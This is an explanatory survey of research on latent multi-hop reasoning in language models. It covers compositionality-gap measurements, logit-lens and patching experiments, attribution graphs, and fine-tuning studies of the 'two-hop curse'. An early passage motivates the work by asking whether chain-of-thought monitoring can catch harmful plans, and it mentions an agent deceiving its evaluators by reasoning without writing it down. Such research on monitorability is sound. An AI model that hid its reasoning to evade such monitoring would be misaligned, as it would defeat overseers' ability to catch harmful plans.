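# Latent multi-hop reasoning in language models and the two-hop curse

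## What a two-hop question tests

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on a very large amount of text, and it picks up facts in the process. Given the words "The performer of Imagine is", a capable model continues with "John Lennon", and given "The spouse of John Lennon is", it continues with "Yoko Ono". A two-hop question requires both facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Lennon's name does not appear in the question, so the first fact has to supply the subject of the second. Models that state each fact correctly often get the combined question wrong when they must answer immediately, and a correct answer does not clearly show that the model combined the two facts.

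The example comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which writes each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. The first fact, (e1, r1, e2), is (Imagine, performer, John Lennon), and the second, (e2, r2, e3), is (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). The shared item, e2, is the bridge entity. If each relation is treated as a function, the answer is r2(r1(e1)) = e3, which means finding the performer and then that person's spouse. The English wording reverses this order and mentions "spouse" before "performer".

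A model performs latent reasoning when it combines the two facts internally, without writing any intermediate step. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) calls this implicit reasoning. In chain of thought (CoT), the model instead writes an intermediate step, such as "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", before the answer. A "no-CoT" test forbids such steps.

Song trivia matters here because it may show how well models can be corrected and supervised. Suppose a developer edits a model so that it names a different performer for some song. The model's answer about the performer's spouse will also change if it derives that answer from the stored fact, but not if it has stored the answer separately. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* that editing basic facts could never be enough in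 the second case.

Developers hope to catch harmful plans by reading an AI agent's chain of thought, which works only if the agent has to write its plan down. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) chose two-hop questions in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* because, if models struggled to link even two facts without writing out their reasoning, the much longer reasoning behind a serious harm would probably have to appear in text. They also doubt how closely two-hop questions match that case, since a trivia question makes a model retrieve both facts from memory, whereas an agent trying to deceive its evaluators might find most of the relevant facts in its prompt.

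### Two lookups in one forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and much of the difficulty of two-hop questions comes from how a transformer produces a word. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for readers without a technical background. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them one after another. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the next token. This whole run is called a forward pass. To produce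 another token, the model appends the new token to the text and runs again.

Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron. Attention lets a position read from the hidden states of earlier positions only. The multilayer perceptron works on each position separately and, according to earlier research, holds much of the model's factual memory. In the running example, the hidden states above "spouse" and "performer" cannot contain anything about the song, because its title comes later. The earliest the bridge entity can appear is at the end of "Imagine", and the model must have the answer ready at the final "is".

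The model also has to retrieve the two facts in the right order, because no later layer can send anything back to an earlier one within the same pass. Balesni and colleagues explain that the first fact must therefore be stored in an earlier layer than the second. If the tenth layer stores who performed "Imagine" and the twentieth stores whom Lennon married, the model can retrieve Lennon and then use him to retrieve Ono. If the two facts are swapped, the model identifies Lennon at layer twenty, too late to look up his wife at layer ten. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half of all pairs would be in a usable order, and more than half if the model stored some facts in several layers.

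Keeping several copies costs memory, and Johnston and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, work out how much. Take a set of N people and R kinds of relation between them, such as "mother" or "boss". Naming one person out of N takes log N bits. A model could then handle two-hop questions in one of three ways:

- It could memorise every two-hop answer separately, at a cost of N × R² × log N bits.
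- It could store each single fact once and apply the same lookup f twice, as f(f(e1, r1), r2). This costs only N × R × log N bits, but the second use of f would require going back to layers that the pass has already left.
- It could store the facts twice, in an early lookup f1 and a late lookup f2, and compute f2(f1(e1, r1), r2), for roughly double the cost of a single store.

Johnston and Belrose trained small transformers on facts about invented people and estimated how much information each network had learned. Their experiments used 17 kinds of relation, so the full table is 17 times the size of the single store. For models that answered immediately, the estimates matched storing the facts twice better than either alternative, though Johnston and Belrose call the fit questionable and note that a transformer could use other algorithms.

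CoT removes the constraint. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the next forward pass takes the name as input at the first layer. The name then passes through every layer that might hold the fact about his marriage, so the second hop becomes an ordinary one-hop question. When Johnston and Belrose let their models write the intermediate step, the storage estimates moved towards the figure for a single copy of each fact, which is consistent with this account.

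### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues gave the failure its standard measure in 2023. They called it the compositionality gap: among the two-hop questions for which a model answers both single-hop questions correctly, the share that it still gets wrong. In symbols,

gap = (both facts right, two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (both facts right).

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests models on 20 two-hop chains, such as Eiffel Tower → France → Paris. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered all 40 single-hop questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 two-hop questions, a gap of 40%. With the questions reworded, it answered 14 two-hop questions correctly, and the gap fell to 30%. Models in this test typically erred by stopping after the first hop. For example, when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, they answered "Denmark".

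Press and colleagues measured the gap on the GPT-3 family, OpenAI's models of the early 2020s, with questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Larger models answered more single-fact questions correctly, but the gap did not shrink. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), single-hop accuracy improved faster than multi-hop accuracy. At the time, this looked like evidence that scaling increases a model's knowledge but not its ability to combine facts.

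Later measurements soften that conclusion. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found that the gap fell from 72% to 39% between the 1-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, although there was no improvement from 70 billion to 405 billion. Their test differs from the original in that it gives the model ten worked input–output pairs instead of a full question, and two of the four tasks behind these figures don't involve facts about the world (one asks for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, the other for arithmetic). They also tested models that reason in text before answering. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model of the same generation. This is what one would expect if writing the bridge down helps, but the two models may differ in other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed.

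The measure's denominator is unreliable because it depends on single-hop answers, which can be inconsistent. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model may answer a single-hop question correctly once and fail on the same fact a moment later, so some apparent failures to combine facts may be failures to recall them. But inconsistent recall can't explain every failure. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on made-up symbols to control every fact the models saw. The models learned the individual facts and still failed on whole classes of two-hop questions.

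### Why a right answer proves little

The numerator is also open to doubt, because a model can reach "Yoko Ono" without passing through Lennon. One test is to leave out the performer and give the model the nonsensical prompt "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model still answers "Yoko Ono", it may well answer the full question without passing through Lennon too.

A model that answers without using the bridge entity is taking a shortcut, which can arise in several ways. The simplest is memorisation. If the training text says that the singer of "Imagine" was married to Yoko Ono, the model can store the two-hop fact as a single fact. The model can also rely on co-occurrence, where the first and last items often appear in the same documents even if no sentence states how they are related. The Eiffel Tower chain is a worse test in this respect than the running example, which is itself rather bad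 because Ono has a co-writing credit on the song and articles about it mention her anyway.

A model can guess a popular answer without using the first item in the question. One question in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but a model might give that answer to any question that calls for a country, whoever the question is about.

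Biran and colleagues screened their questions with two truncated prompts, "The spouse of Imagine is" and "The spouse of the performer is", and dropped any question whose answer a model gave to either. This removed 10% to 14% of the 82,020 questions, depending on the model. The second prompt works well for catching popular guesses. The first is less reliable for catching answers based on co-occurrence, since the full wording may trigger a learned association between song and spouse that the garbled wording does not.

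Companies rarely publish their training text, so Yang and colleagues searched 4.8 billion public documents as a stand-in and kept only questions whose first and last items never appeared in the same document. This left 7,232 of roughly 100,000 candidates. After also removing guessable cases, they found that models combined known facts at about a third of the rate seen on an unscreened set of the same question types. They also found that in 85% of the questions Press and colleagues had used, the two end items occurred together in a single public corpus. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, the figure was 100%. Shortcuts add right answers, so the gap Press and colleagues reported was, if anything, too small.

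Another remedy is to write questions that nobody would have reason to answer in print. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* uses questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year (1900 + the atomic number of technetium). He designed each type of question so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and newer models do much better on these questions than older ones. He also avoided phrases that work as names. "The 17th US president" is so often used to introduce Andrew Johnson that a question about the 17th president's birthday is closer to one hop than two.

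Balesni and colleagues go further by inventing facts and teaching them to a model through fine-tuning, which is additional training on a small set of new text. Because the people and birthplaces are invented, no document from the original training can link them. In this setting they found the two-hop curse, a model's failure to combine separately learned facts that it can state individually.

All of these precautions narrow down what else could explain an answer. Researchers can also look for the bridge entity in the model's hidden states. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes a hidden state from a middle layer and converts it into next-token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. If "John" or "Lennon" ranks high at the end of "Imagine", the hidden state there contains information about the bridge entity. The method works poorly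 on some models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Even a clear result doesn't show that the model uses the information.

Patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. In the example that Lincroft and colleagues give, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" in one forward pass and "The Colosseum is in" in another. A third pass repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one hidden state with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that hidden state carried the information that decided the answer. For a two-hop question, the equivalent test replaces the hidden state at "Imagine" with one from the same question about a different song, then checks whether the model names the spouse of that song's performer.

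## How the two hops happen inside the network

Yang and colleagues looked for each hop in Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (February 2024). They combined the logit lens with an intervention on hidden states, and built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Their main example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is his mother, Lula.

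For the first hop they defined an entity recall score, which applies the logit lens at the last token of the song's title:

EntRec(l) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x_l) · W_U)[first token of the bridge entity]

Here x_l is the hidden state after layer l. LayerNorm rescales it, W_U is the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is the log probability of "Stevie" if the model produced a token directly from x_l.

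The score means little on its own, so Yang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts. They altered the phrase so that it no longer described Wonder, replacing either "Superstition" with "Thriller" or "the singer" with "a plagiarist". A prompt passes the first-hop test if the score for "Stevie" is higher in the original than in the altered version. A model with no information about the bridge entity would pass half the time.

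The second-hop test needs a measure of whether the model draws on what it knows about Wonder. The consistency score compares the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt, p2, with its predictions for the one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", p1:

CnstScore = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2)

H is the cross-entropy, which grows as one set of predictions matches the other less closely, so a higher score means that the two prompts lead to more similar predictions. If a model has stored the wrong woman as Wonder's mother and names her in response to both prompts, accuracy would not show that the model is using that false fact.

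Yang and colleagues then shifted the hidden state in the direction that raises the recall score fastest, to x_l + α∇EntRec(x_l), and calculated whether consistency started to rise as α increased from zero. If it did, the prompt passed. The pass rate expected by chance is again one half, and a randomly initialised network scored about one half.

| Share of prompts that pass, at the best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
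|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song (or other first item) replaced | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| First hop, relation replaced | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

The first hop gets stronger as models get larger, but the second does not. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why the compositionality gap did not shrink in larger models. On the 7B model, up to 46% of prompts passed both tests, compared with 25% expected by chance. But if the two tests were independent, about 45% of prompts (0.71 × 0.64) would pass both, so the joint figure is little evidence that the two hops work together on the same prompts.

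Results also vary widely between types of question, which the averages don't show. Yang and colleagues report strong evidence for the whole path in up to 23% of types, and describe it as occurring in more than 80% of cases. But 80% was their threshold for each hop separately, and their threshold for both hops together was 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). On the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types (23%) passed that combined threshold when they replaced the first item, and nine passed when they replaced the relation. On the smaller models, between three and seven types passed.

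### What the logit lens misses

The recall score depends on the logit lens, which detects the bridge entity very poorly. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) used 1,302 facts linking a written work to its author, all of which the open model Qwen2.5-7B could state. The lens placed the author among its ten most likely tokens for 78% of the facts when applied at the end of a prompt such as "Hamlet was written by". It did so for at most 0.1% at any layer from 8 to 26 when applied at the end of the title in "The person who wrote Hamlet died in".

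Part of the explanation is that the lens shows likely next words, and the next word after the title is "died". A hidden state could carry Shakespeare in a form that later layers can use without making "Shakespeare" a likely next word. Shi's view is that the model has stored the fact as something to output, and often does not have the author available at the bridge position at all. Both explanations are probably partly right. Qwen answered 27% of a set of these two-hop questions correctly, far more than the lens would suggest, although some of those answers may have come from shortcuts. Putting the model's own representation of the author into the bridge position raised the figure to 39%, so the representation at that position does affect the answers.

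Yang and colleagues' test can still detect information about the bridge entity because it does not require that entity to rank highly. Suppose that "Stevie" is the 20,000th most likely token after "Superstition" and the 25,000th after "Thriller". A top-ten count would record two failures, but the relative test records a success. If the hidden states held no information about Wonder, such differences would go in either direction equally often, and the pass rate would stay near 0.5.

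This test can't distinguish a resolved first hop from a faint association. "Superstition" might make "Stevie" slightly more likely just because the two often appear together. Replacing the relation helps separate these cases, because it changes only "singer" and keeps the title. The 70B model still passed that version 76% of the time.

### From an early bridge to a late answer

In June 2024 Biran and colleagues switched to Patchscopes, a more sensitive way of reading hidden states that uses the model itself as the decoder. The researchers take a second prompt, which lists a few names with a short description of each and ends in a placeholder, "x". They replace the hidden state at "x" with one copied from the two-hop prompt and let the model continue writing. If it describes John Lennon, the copied state contained Lennon.

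They applied this to four models from the LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 families and two from Pythia, an open research family. For each model, they drew two groups from the questions that passed their shortcut filters. One group contained two-hop questions the model had answered correctly while knowing the first fact, and the other contained those it had answered wrongly despite knowing both facts. Each group had between 172 and 656 questions.

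Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity at the end of "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and group, mostly from early layers. The answer appeared later, at the final "is". For questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge first appeared at layer 7.7 of 40 on average, and the answer at layer 16.9.

To find how information moves between the two positions, Biran and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to "Imagine" over seven layers at a time and checked whether the output changed. They also looked for the bridge entity directly at the final position. At least one of these methods detected a transfer in 71% to 97% of cases, typically in the middle layers. In the resulting path, early layers identify Lennon at "Imagine", attention carries the information to the final position, and later layers produce "Yoko Ono".

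The model may not follow this pathway for every correct answer. Researchers using Patchscopes could not find the bridge entity in 25% to 54% of correctly answered questions, even though they tried each hidden state at every layer of the decoding prompt and sampled three continuations each time. Either the method misses some bridge entities or the model reached those answers another way.

The failures are more surprising because the bridge was present nearly as often as in the successes, so a model that gets the spouse wrong has often identified the performer. *Hopping Too Late* attributes these failures to the bridge emerging after the layers that hold the second fact. The timing only modestly supports this explanation. The bridge appeared later on average in failures than in successes in four of the six models, by 3 layers in LLaMA 3 8B but by only 0.2 in LLaMA 2 7B. It appeared slightly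 earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

A better test is to give the model the layers it supposedly ran out of, which Biran and colleagues call back-patching:

1. The model processes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and gets it wrong. The researchers save the hidden state at one position, such as the end of "Imagine", after a later layer (say, layer 15).
2. They run the same prompt again. At an earlier layer (say, layer 5), they overwrite the hidden state at the same position with the saved one.
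3. The pass continues as normal, so the saved state goes through layers 6 to 15 a second time.
4. They check whether the model now answers "Yoko Ono".

If the model identifies Lennon only at layer 15 but the fact about his marriage is stored at layer 10, the second run gives the model another chance to look up that fact. Looped transformers build a similar repetition into the network itself.

Back-patching fixed between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. Biran and colleagues tried every pair of a later and an earlier layer and counted a question as fixed if any pair gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and nobody can pick the right one without already knowing the answer. With that many attempts, some of the successes may also be luck. These percentages are therefore upper bounds on what rerunning layers could achieve, not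 the accuracy of a usable method. Biran and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend CoT for anyone who only wants better answers.

The model may also recall the facts too weakly, whatever the timing. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) identifies the units in the multilayer perceptrons that contribute most to each single-hop answer. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, these units were 8% to 13% less active during two-hop questions without CoT than during the single-hop questions. Amplifying the units for both facts corrected 31% to 38% of wrong answers. Amplifying the same number of random units corrected 1% to 3% in two of the models but 18% in LLaMA 2 7B, so the effect in that model is less specific to the chosen units than it looks. Switching off the units for the first fact alone made only 32% to 38% of the right answers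 wrong. Many of the other answers may not have depended on that fact, or the model may also store it elsewhere.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known example of latent two-hop reasoning is Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model, which Anthropic released commercially in October 2024, produces this answer.

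Individual neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The Anthropic team therefore trained a substitute for the model's multilayer perceptrons, built from 30 million "features". Only a few of these are active at any time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the team can draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to other features and, eventually, to the answer. They group related features by hand.

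In the Dallas graph, the features for Dallas activate a group for Texas, and the word "capital" activates a group that pushes the model towards naming a capital. Together, the two groups raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the model uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut on the same question.

The graph describes the substitute model, which only approximates Claude, so the team tested it by intervening in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the "name a capital" group, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the "name a capital" group made the model produce words that were not capitals. The team then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they returned to the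 Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Here the researchers found the bridge entity behind one specific answer, replaced it, and got the answer that the replacement implied. This is evidence that the original answer went through the bridge entity, which Yang and colleagues' average pass rates don't establish for any particular answer. The researchers also found the model using both routes at once, which undermines the assumption that a model either reasons through a question or takes a shortcut.

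One prompt can't show how common this mechanism is. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. The swap also doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas. Strongly activated California features could override a direct link from Dallas to Austin even if that link had contributed most to the original answer. And because the graph takes Claude's attention patterns as given, it doesn't explain why the model attended to particular tokens.

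Researchers have since reproduced the result on open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, found Texas features in Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, and repeated the swap. Before the swap, "Austin" was the top answer, with a probability of 0.44. Afterwards, "Sacramento" led with 0.30, and "Austin" fell to 0.09. The swap required a strong intervention, in which they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10. The replication is not fully independent, since two of its four authors, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, also worked on the original.

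In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) went beyond a single prompt by writing 100 such questions for the same Gemma model, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. They had another language model group the features in each graph, and it found the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. People checking the other three found it in two. Doubling the activity of these features raised the probability of the right answer, and switching them off lowered it, even on questions the model got wrong. So on capital questions, at least, the intermediate step is close to universal in this model. But places and their capitals appear together constantly in ordinary text, and we can't tell from these results how often the intermediate step would appear for rarer combinations of facts.

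The most detailed replication, *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), examines where Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, uses the bridge. It applies the logit lens and a newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, which accounts for how later layers usually transform a hidden state. On the Dallas prompt, the Jacobian lens ranked "Texas" highly at the word "Dallas" from layer 6, but "Texas" did not become the top word there until layer 28. Someone checking only the top word would have concluded that the bridge appeared very late.

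Across their capital questions, replacing the state or country at the city's position could redirect the answer 92% to 98% of the time. The state or country was also readable at the final position, where the answer emerges, but changing it there made no difference. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model does not use it there. Biran and colleagues could also often decode the bridge at the final position, but in three of their six models it first appeared there later, on average, than the answer did. Zahedi and colleagues' finding may explain why.

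## Why facts learned by fine-tuning often fail to combine

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on facts about invented people to test whether the models could combine facts they had only seen separately. The first version of their paper, *The Two-Hop Curse* (November 2024), reported that models failed completely unless they wrote out the intermediate step, and suggested that LLMs may lack any general ability to reason latently.

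They later added a notice to that version, warning that newer evidence contradicted it and supported a more nuanced reading. The September 2025 revision, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, makes a narrower claim. Models still fail when fine-tuning teaches both facts in separate documents, but they sometimes succeed when one of the facts comes from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues now say the total failure may depend on the test design, and they no longer take it as a sign that agents must write down their reasoning.

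### Russ, Hay and Showing

Balesni and colleagues generated 693 fictional triplets, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birthplace. They used names that Llama 3 treats as single tokens. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing, so the two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born.

For 450 triplets, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with chain of thought (CoT). For the other 243, it contained only the two separate facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test. The 450 worked examples were meant to teach the model to combine facts, a skill it could then apply to the other triplets. With 30 paraphrases of each item, the training data came to 68,580 question–answer pairs.

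Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They did well on the test questions with chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning but performed at chance without it.

Accuracy alone could hide partial progress, because a model might come to favour the right city slightly without ever ranking it first. So the researchers also measured the loss on the right answer, which falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability, and compared it with the loss on the answer to another test question chosen at random. In the two open models, the two losses were nearly identical throughout training, which showed that the models had not come to favour the right city even slightly.

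Layer order can't be the whole explanation, since chance should have put about half the pairs in a usable order. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama. They repeated a cycle of training only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, then every layer on the two-hop examples, but accuracy did not improve.

They also tried to make the model represent Hay at the end of the phrase "Russ's spouse", by adding a penalty on the hidden state after layer 10 of 32. One penalty used the logit lens to make "Hay" a likely next token there. Another pulled the hidden state towards the vector that the network uses for "Hay" as an input token. Neither raised accuracy. The penalty fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on new ones, so the model had memorised the bridge entities it was trained on and didn't represent the right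 ones on the test questions. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a properly represented bridge entity would have been enough to raise accuracy.

### Cases where facts do combine

Llama answered some of the held-out two-hop questions without chain-of-thought reasoning when a single training document stated both facts, such as Russ's marriage to Hay and then Hay's birthplace. It also answered some without fine-tuning when the prompt listed the two facts among facts from ten other triplets.

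These successes are weaker evidence than they look. As Balesni and colleagues suggest, the model can learn a direct link between the two names because "Showing" follows "Russ" in the same document. Adding details between the two facts, such as Russ's height and his love of bouldering, made little difference. Adding the facts of ten other triplets brought accuracy down to chance, although the loss stayed somewhat better than random. When the facts are in the prompt, the model can attend to both directly instead of retrieving them from memory.

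The revision adds a semi-synthetic test, which is more informative. An invented person, such as Zara Hughes-Marsjanska, works at a real landmark, and the model must name the city that landmark is in. The model had already learned the landmark's city before fine-tuning, which teaches it where Zara works. No document links Zara to the city.

Average accuracy was about 20%, compared with about 65% when the question named the landmark. It varied widely with the kind of thing that linked the two facts. Some of the 20% is guesswork. When Shi repeated the test, Llama-3-8B got 8% of the questions right before it had learned anything about the invented people. Still, the result is much better than the complete failure with Russ, and any explanation has to account for the difference.

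### An output that may not work as an input

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model forms two unconnected representations of Hay. It learns from "Russ's spouse is Hay" to reach a hidden state that makes "Hay" the next token. It learns from "Hay was born in Showing" how to respond when "Hay" is an input token. Nothing in the training forces these two representations to match, so the one that lets the model name Hay may be useless for looking up Hay's birthplace. CoT avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay", which then becomes an input token.

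They present this as speculation, but if it is right, training that brings the two representations together should allow the facts to combine. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested this on small transformers they trained from scratch on made-up symbols. In terms of the running example, they replaced "Hay" in "Hay's birthplace" with the hidden state from the end of "Russ's spouse", and the model could not produce the right city.

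The next experiment added training examples that repeat the bridge entity, such as "Hay → Hay", called an identity bridge. In the simplest setting, models then answered almost every two-hop question correctly, without having seen any two-hop examples.

The models seem to have managed this without latent reasoning. Lin and colleagues analysed a one-layer network that adds up the contributions of its input tokens:

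scores(Russ, spouse, birthplace) = W[Russ] + W[spouse] + W[birthplace]

Each W[token] is a list with one score for every possible answer. This network cannot find Hay first and then look up a birthplace, so it can only succeed if Russ's own list gives "Showing" a high score. The identity examples cause this indirectly. Hay's list has to give high scores to both "Hay" and "Showing", and Russ's list has to give a high score to "Hay". Gradient descent tends towards solutions in which similar lists share their structure (formally, a W with a low nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values), so Russ's list comes to give "Showing" a high score too. Lin and colleagues prove that, in a large enough dataset of this simple kind, the right answer gets the highest score with identity examples but not without them.

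Full transformers behaved much like the one-layer network. Their accuracy fell as the number of relations per person rose from one to nine. We would expect this from direct links, because a link from Russ to Showing is less useful if Russ also has a boss and a mother who were born elsewhere. Smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay recovered much of the accuracy. They also brought the hidden states for "Russ's spouse" and "Hay" closer together, so those models may have been doing something more like a real first hop.

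This result weakens the claim in the 2024 version of Balesni and colleagues' paper that above-chance accuracy on invented facts is "undeniable evidence" of latent reasoning. A model can apparently reach that accuracy through a direct link that no document stated. The identity bridge doesn't fully explain the original failure either. Lin and colleagues find that pretrained models learn to repeat a given word anyway, and Llama 3 8B can surely repeat "Hay". If that ability were enough, the model should have answered the question about Russ easily.

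### How the model has used the second fact before

Other work on small models suggests that the second fact must already have served as a second hop. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied grokking, in which a model starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Their models eventually stored the individual facts in the lower layers and a second copy of those needed for second hops in the upper layers. Johnston and Belrose later inferred the same double storage from information content.

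Storing each fact twice takes less space than memorising a long list of two-hop answers, so training favours it more strongly when there are more two-hop examples per fact. Balesni and colleagues used one two-hop fact for every two single facts, and they acknowledge that this ratio may have been too low.

But more examples might not have helped with Russ. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 made-up facts and 273,600 two-hop questions, leaving 2,000 of the facts out of the two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new questions if their second fact had been the second hop in a training question, even when the first fact had only appeared alone. If the second fact had only appeared alone, as Hay's birthplace does, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued.

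One explanation is that the upper layers never learn to look up the fine-tuned facts. When the model is asked directly for Hay's birthplace, its lower layers find the answer, Showing, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In the two-hop question, the lower layers must first find Hay, which leaves the upper layers to look up the birthplace.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by further training the upper layers on the 2,000 isolated facts, using hidden states as input instead of words. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, even though this extra training included no two-hop questions. They also built a looped version that runs the same four layers twice, so that whatever the model learns for the first hop is available for the second. It correctly answered 97% of questions when only the second fact was isolated and 84% when both were. On real facts from Wikidata,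 the figures were 79% and 66%.

This may also explain why forcing the layer order didn't help Llama. Layers 12 to 24 learned the birthplaces from prompts that contained the word "Hay", so training never required them to retrieve a birthplace from the hidden state that "Russ's spouse" produces. But sharing layers isn't guaranteed to fix this. According to *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), a model with shared layers can grok without forming a circuit that generalises, and even a model with such a circuit may not extend it to new facts as expected.

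Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, studied the question in ordinary English. They pretrained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. When trained on biographies alone, the models recalled up to 97% of single facts about held-out people but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions correctly. Two-hop accuracy was equally low for models with 124 million to 774 million parameters.

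They then added text that combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, but only for one group of people. After fine-tuning on questions about some of that group, the best model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about the rest of the group. For people who had appeared only in biographies, no version got above 2%. The gains came from text that left the friend unnamed, as the test questions did. Text that always named the friend did not help by itself.

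Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model has to see people in such combined contexts during pretraining before it can combine facts about them. The 76% may include memorised answers, since the pretraining text had already stated two-hop facts about these people. The biography-only people's friends were also biography-only, so neither fact in the questions about them had ever appeared in combination. The experiment therefore can't show which fact needed the exposure, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest it was the second.

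That would also fit the semi-synthetic test. Zara is new to the model, but the model has probably seen the landmark mentioned in many contexts, including some where it needed the landmark's location and the text didn't state it. The model knows the second fact 65% of the time but succeeds only about 20% of the time, and this gap remains unexplained.

### Teaching the bridge in the form the model reads

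Shi (November 2026) addresses this remaining gap. In one example, fine-tuning teaches Qwen2.5-7B that the Russian figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country of citizenship, the model answers "Latvia" instead of "Latvian". It has learned her new citizenship and had already learned which language is spoken in Latvia, but it doesn't combine the two facts.

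To find out which hop fails, Shi used patching:

1. The original model reads "This is about Latvia", and Shi saves the hidden state at "Latvia" after a chosen layer.
2. The fine-tuned model reads the two-hop question. At the end of the phrase that describes the country, Shi replaces the hidden state after the same layer with the saved one.
3. The forward pass continues as normal, and Shi checks whether the model now answers "Latvian".

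Shi applied this to 213 questions and several fine-tuning methods. Accuracy in Qwen2.5 rose from 21–28% to about 55%, slightly above the original model's 51% on facts it already had. Patching in the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second hop therefore still works after fine-tuning, as long as it receives Latvia in a usable form.

Fine-tuning usually doesn't store new facts in that form. After layer 24 of 28, the hidden state at the end of the phrase was closer to the new country than to the old one in 38% of questions, up from 23% before fine-tuning. In most cases, the model could state the new country but still represented the old one where the second hop needed the new one. CaKE, a method that has another language model write reasoning practice questions for each new fact, didn't fix this. It scored 27%, against 30% for plain fine-tuning.

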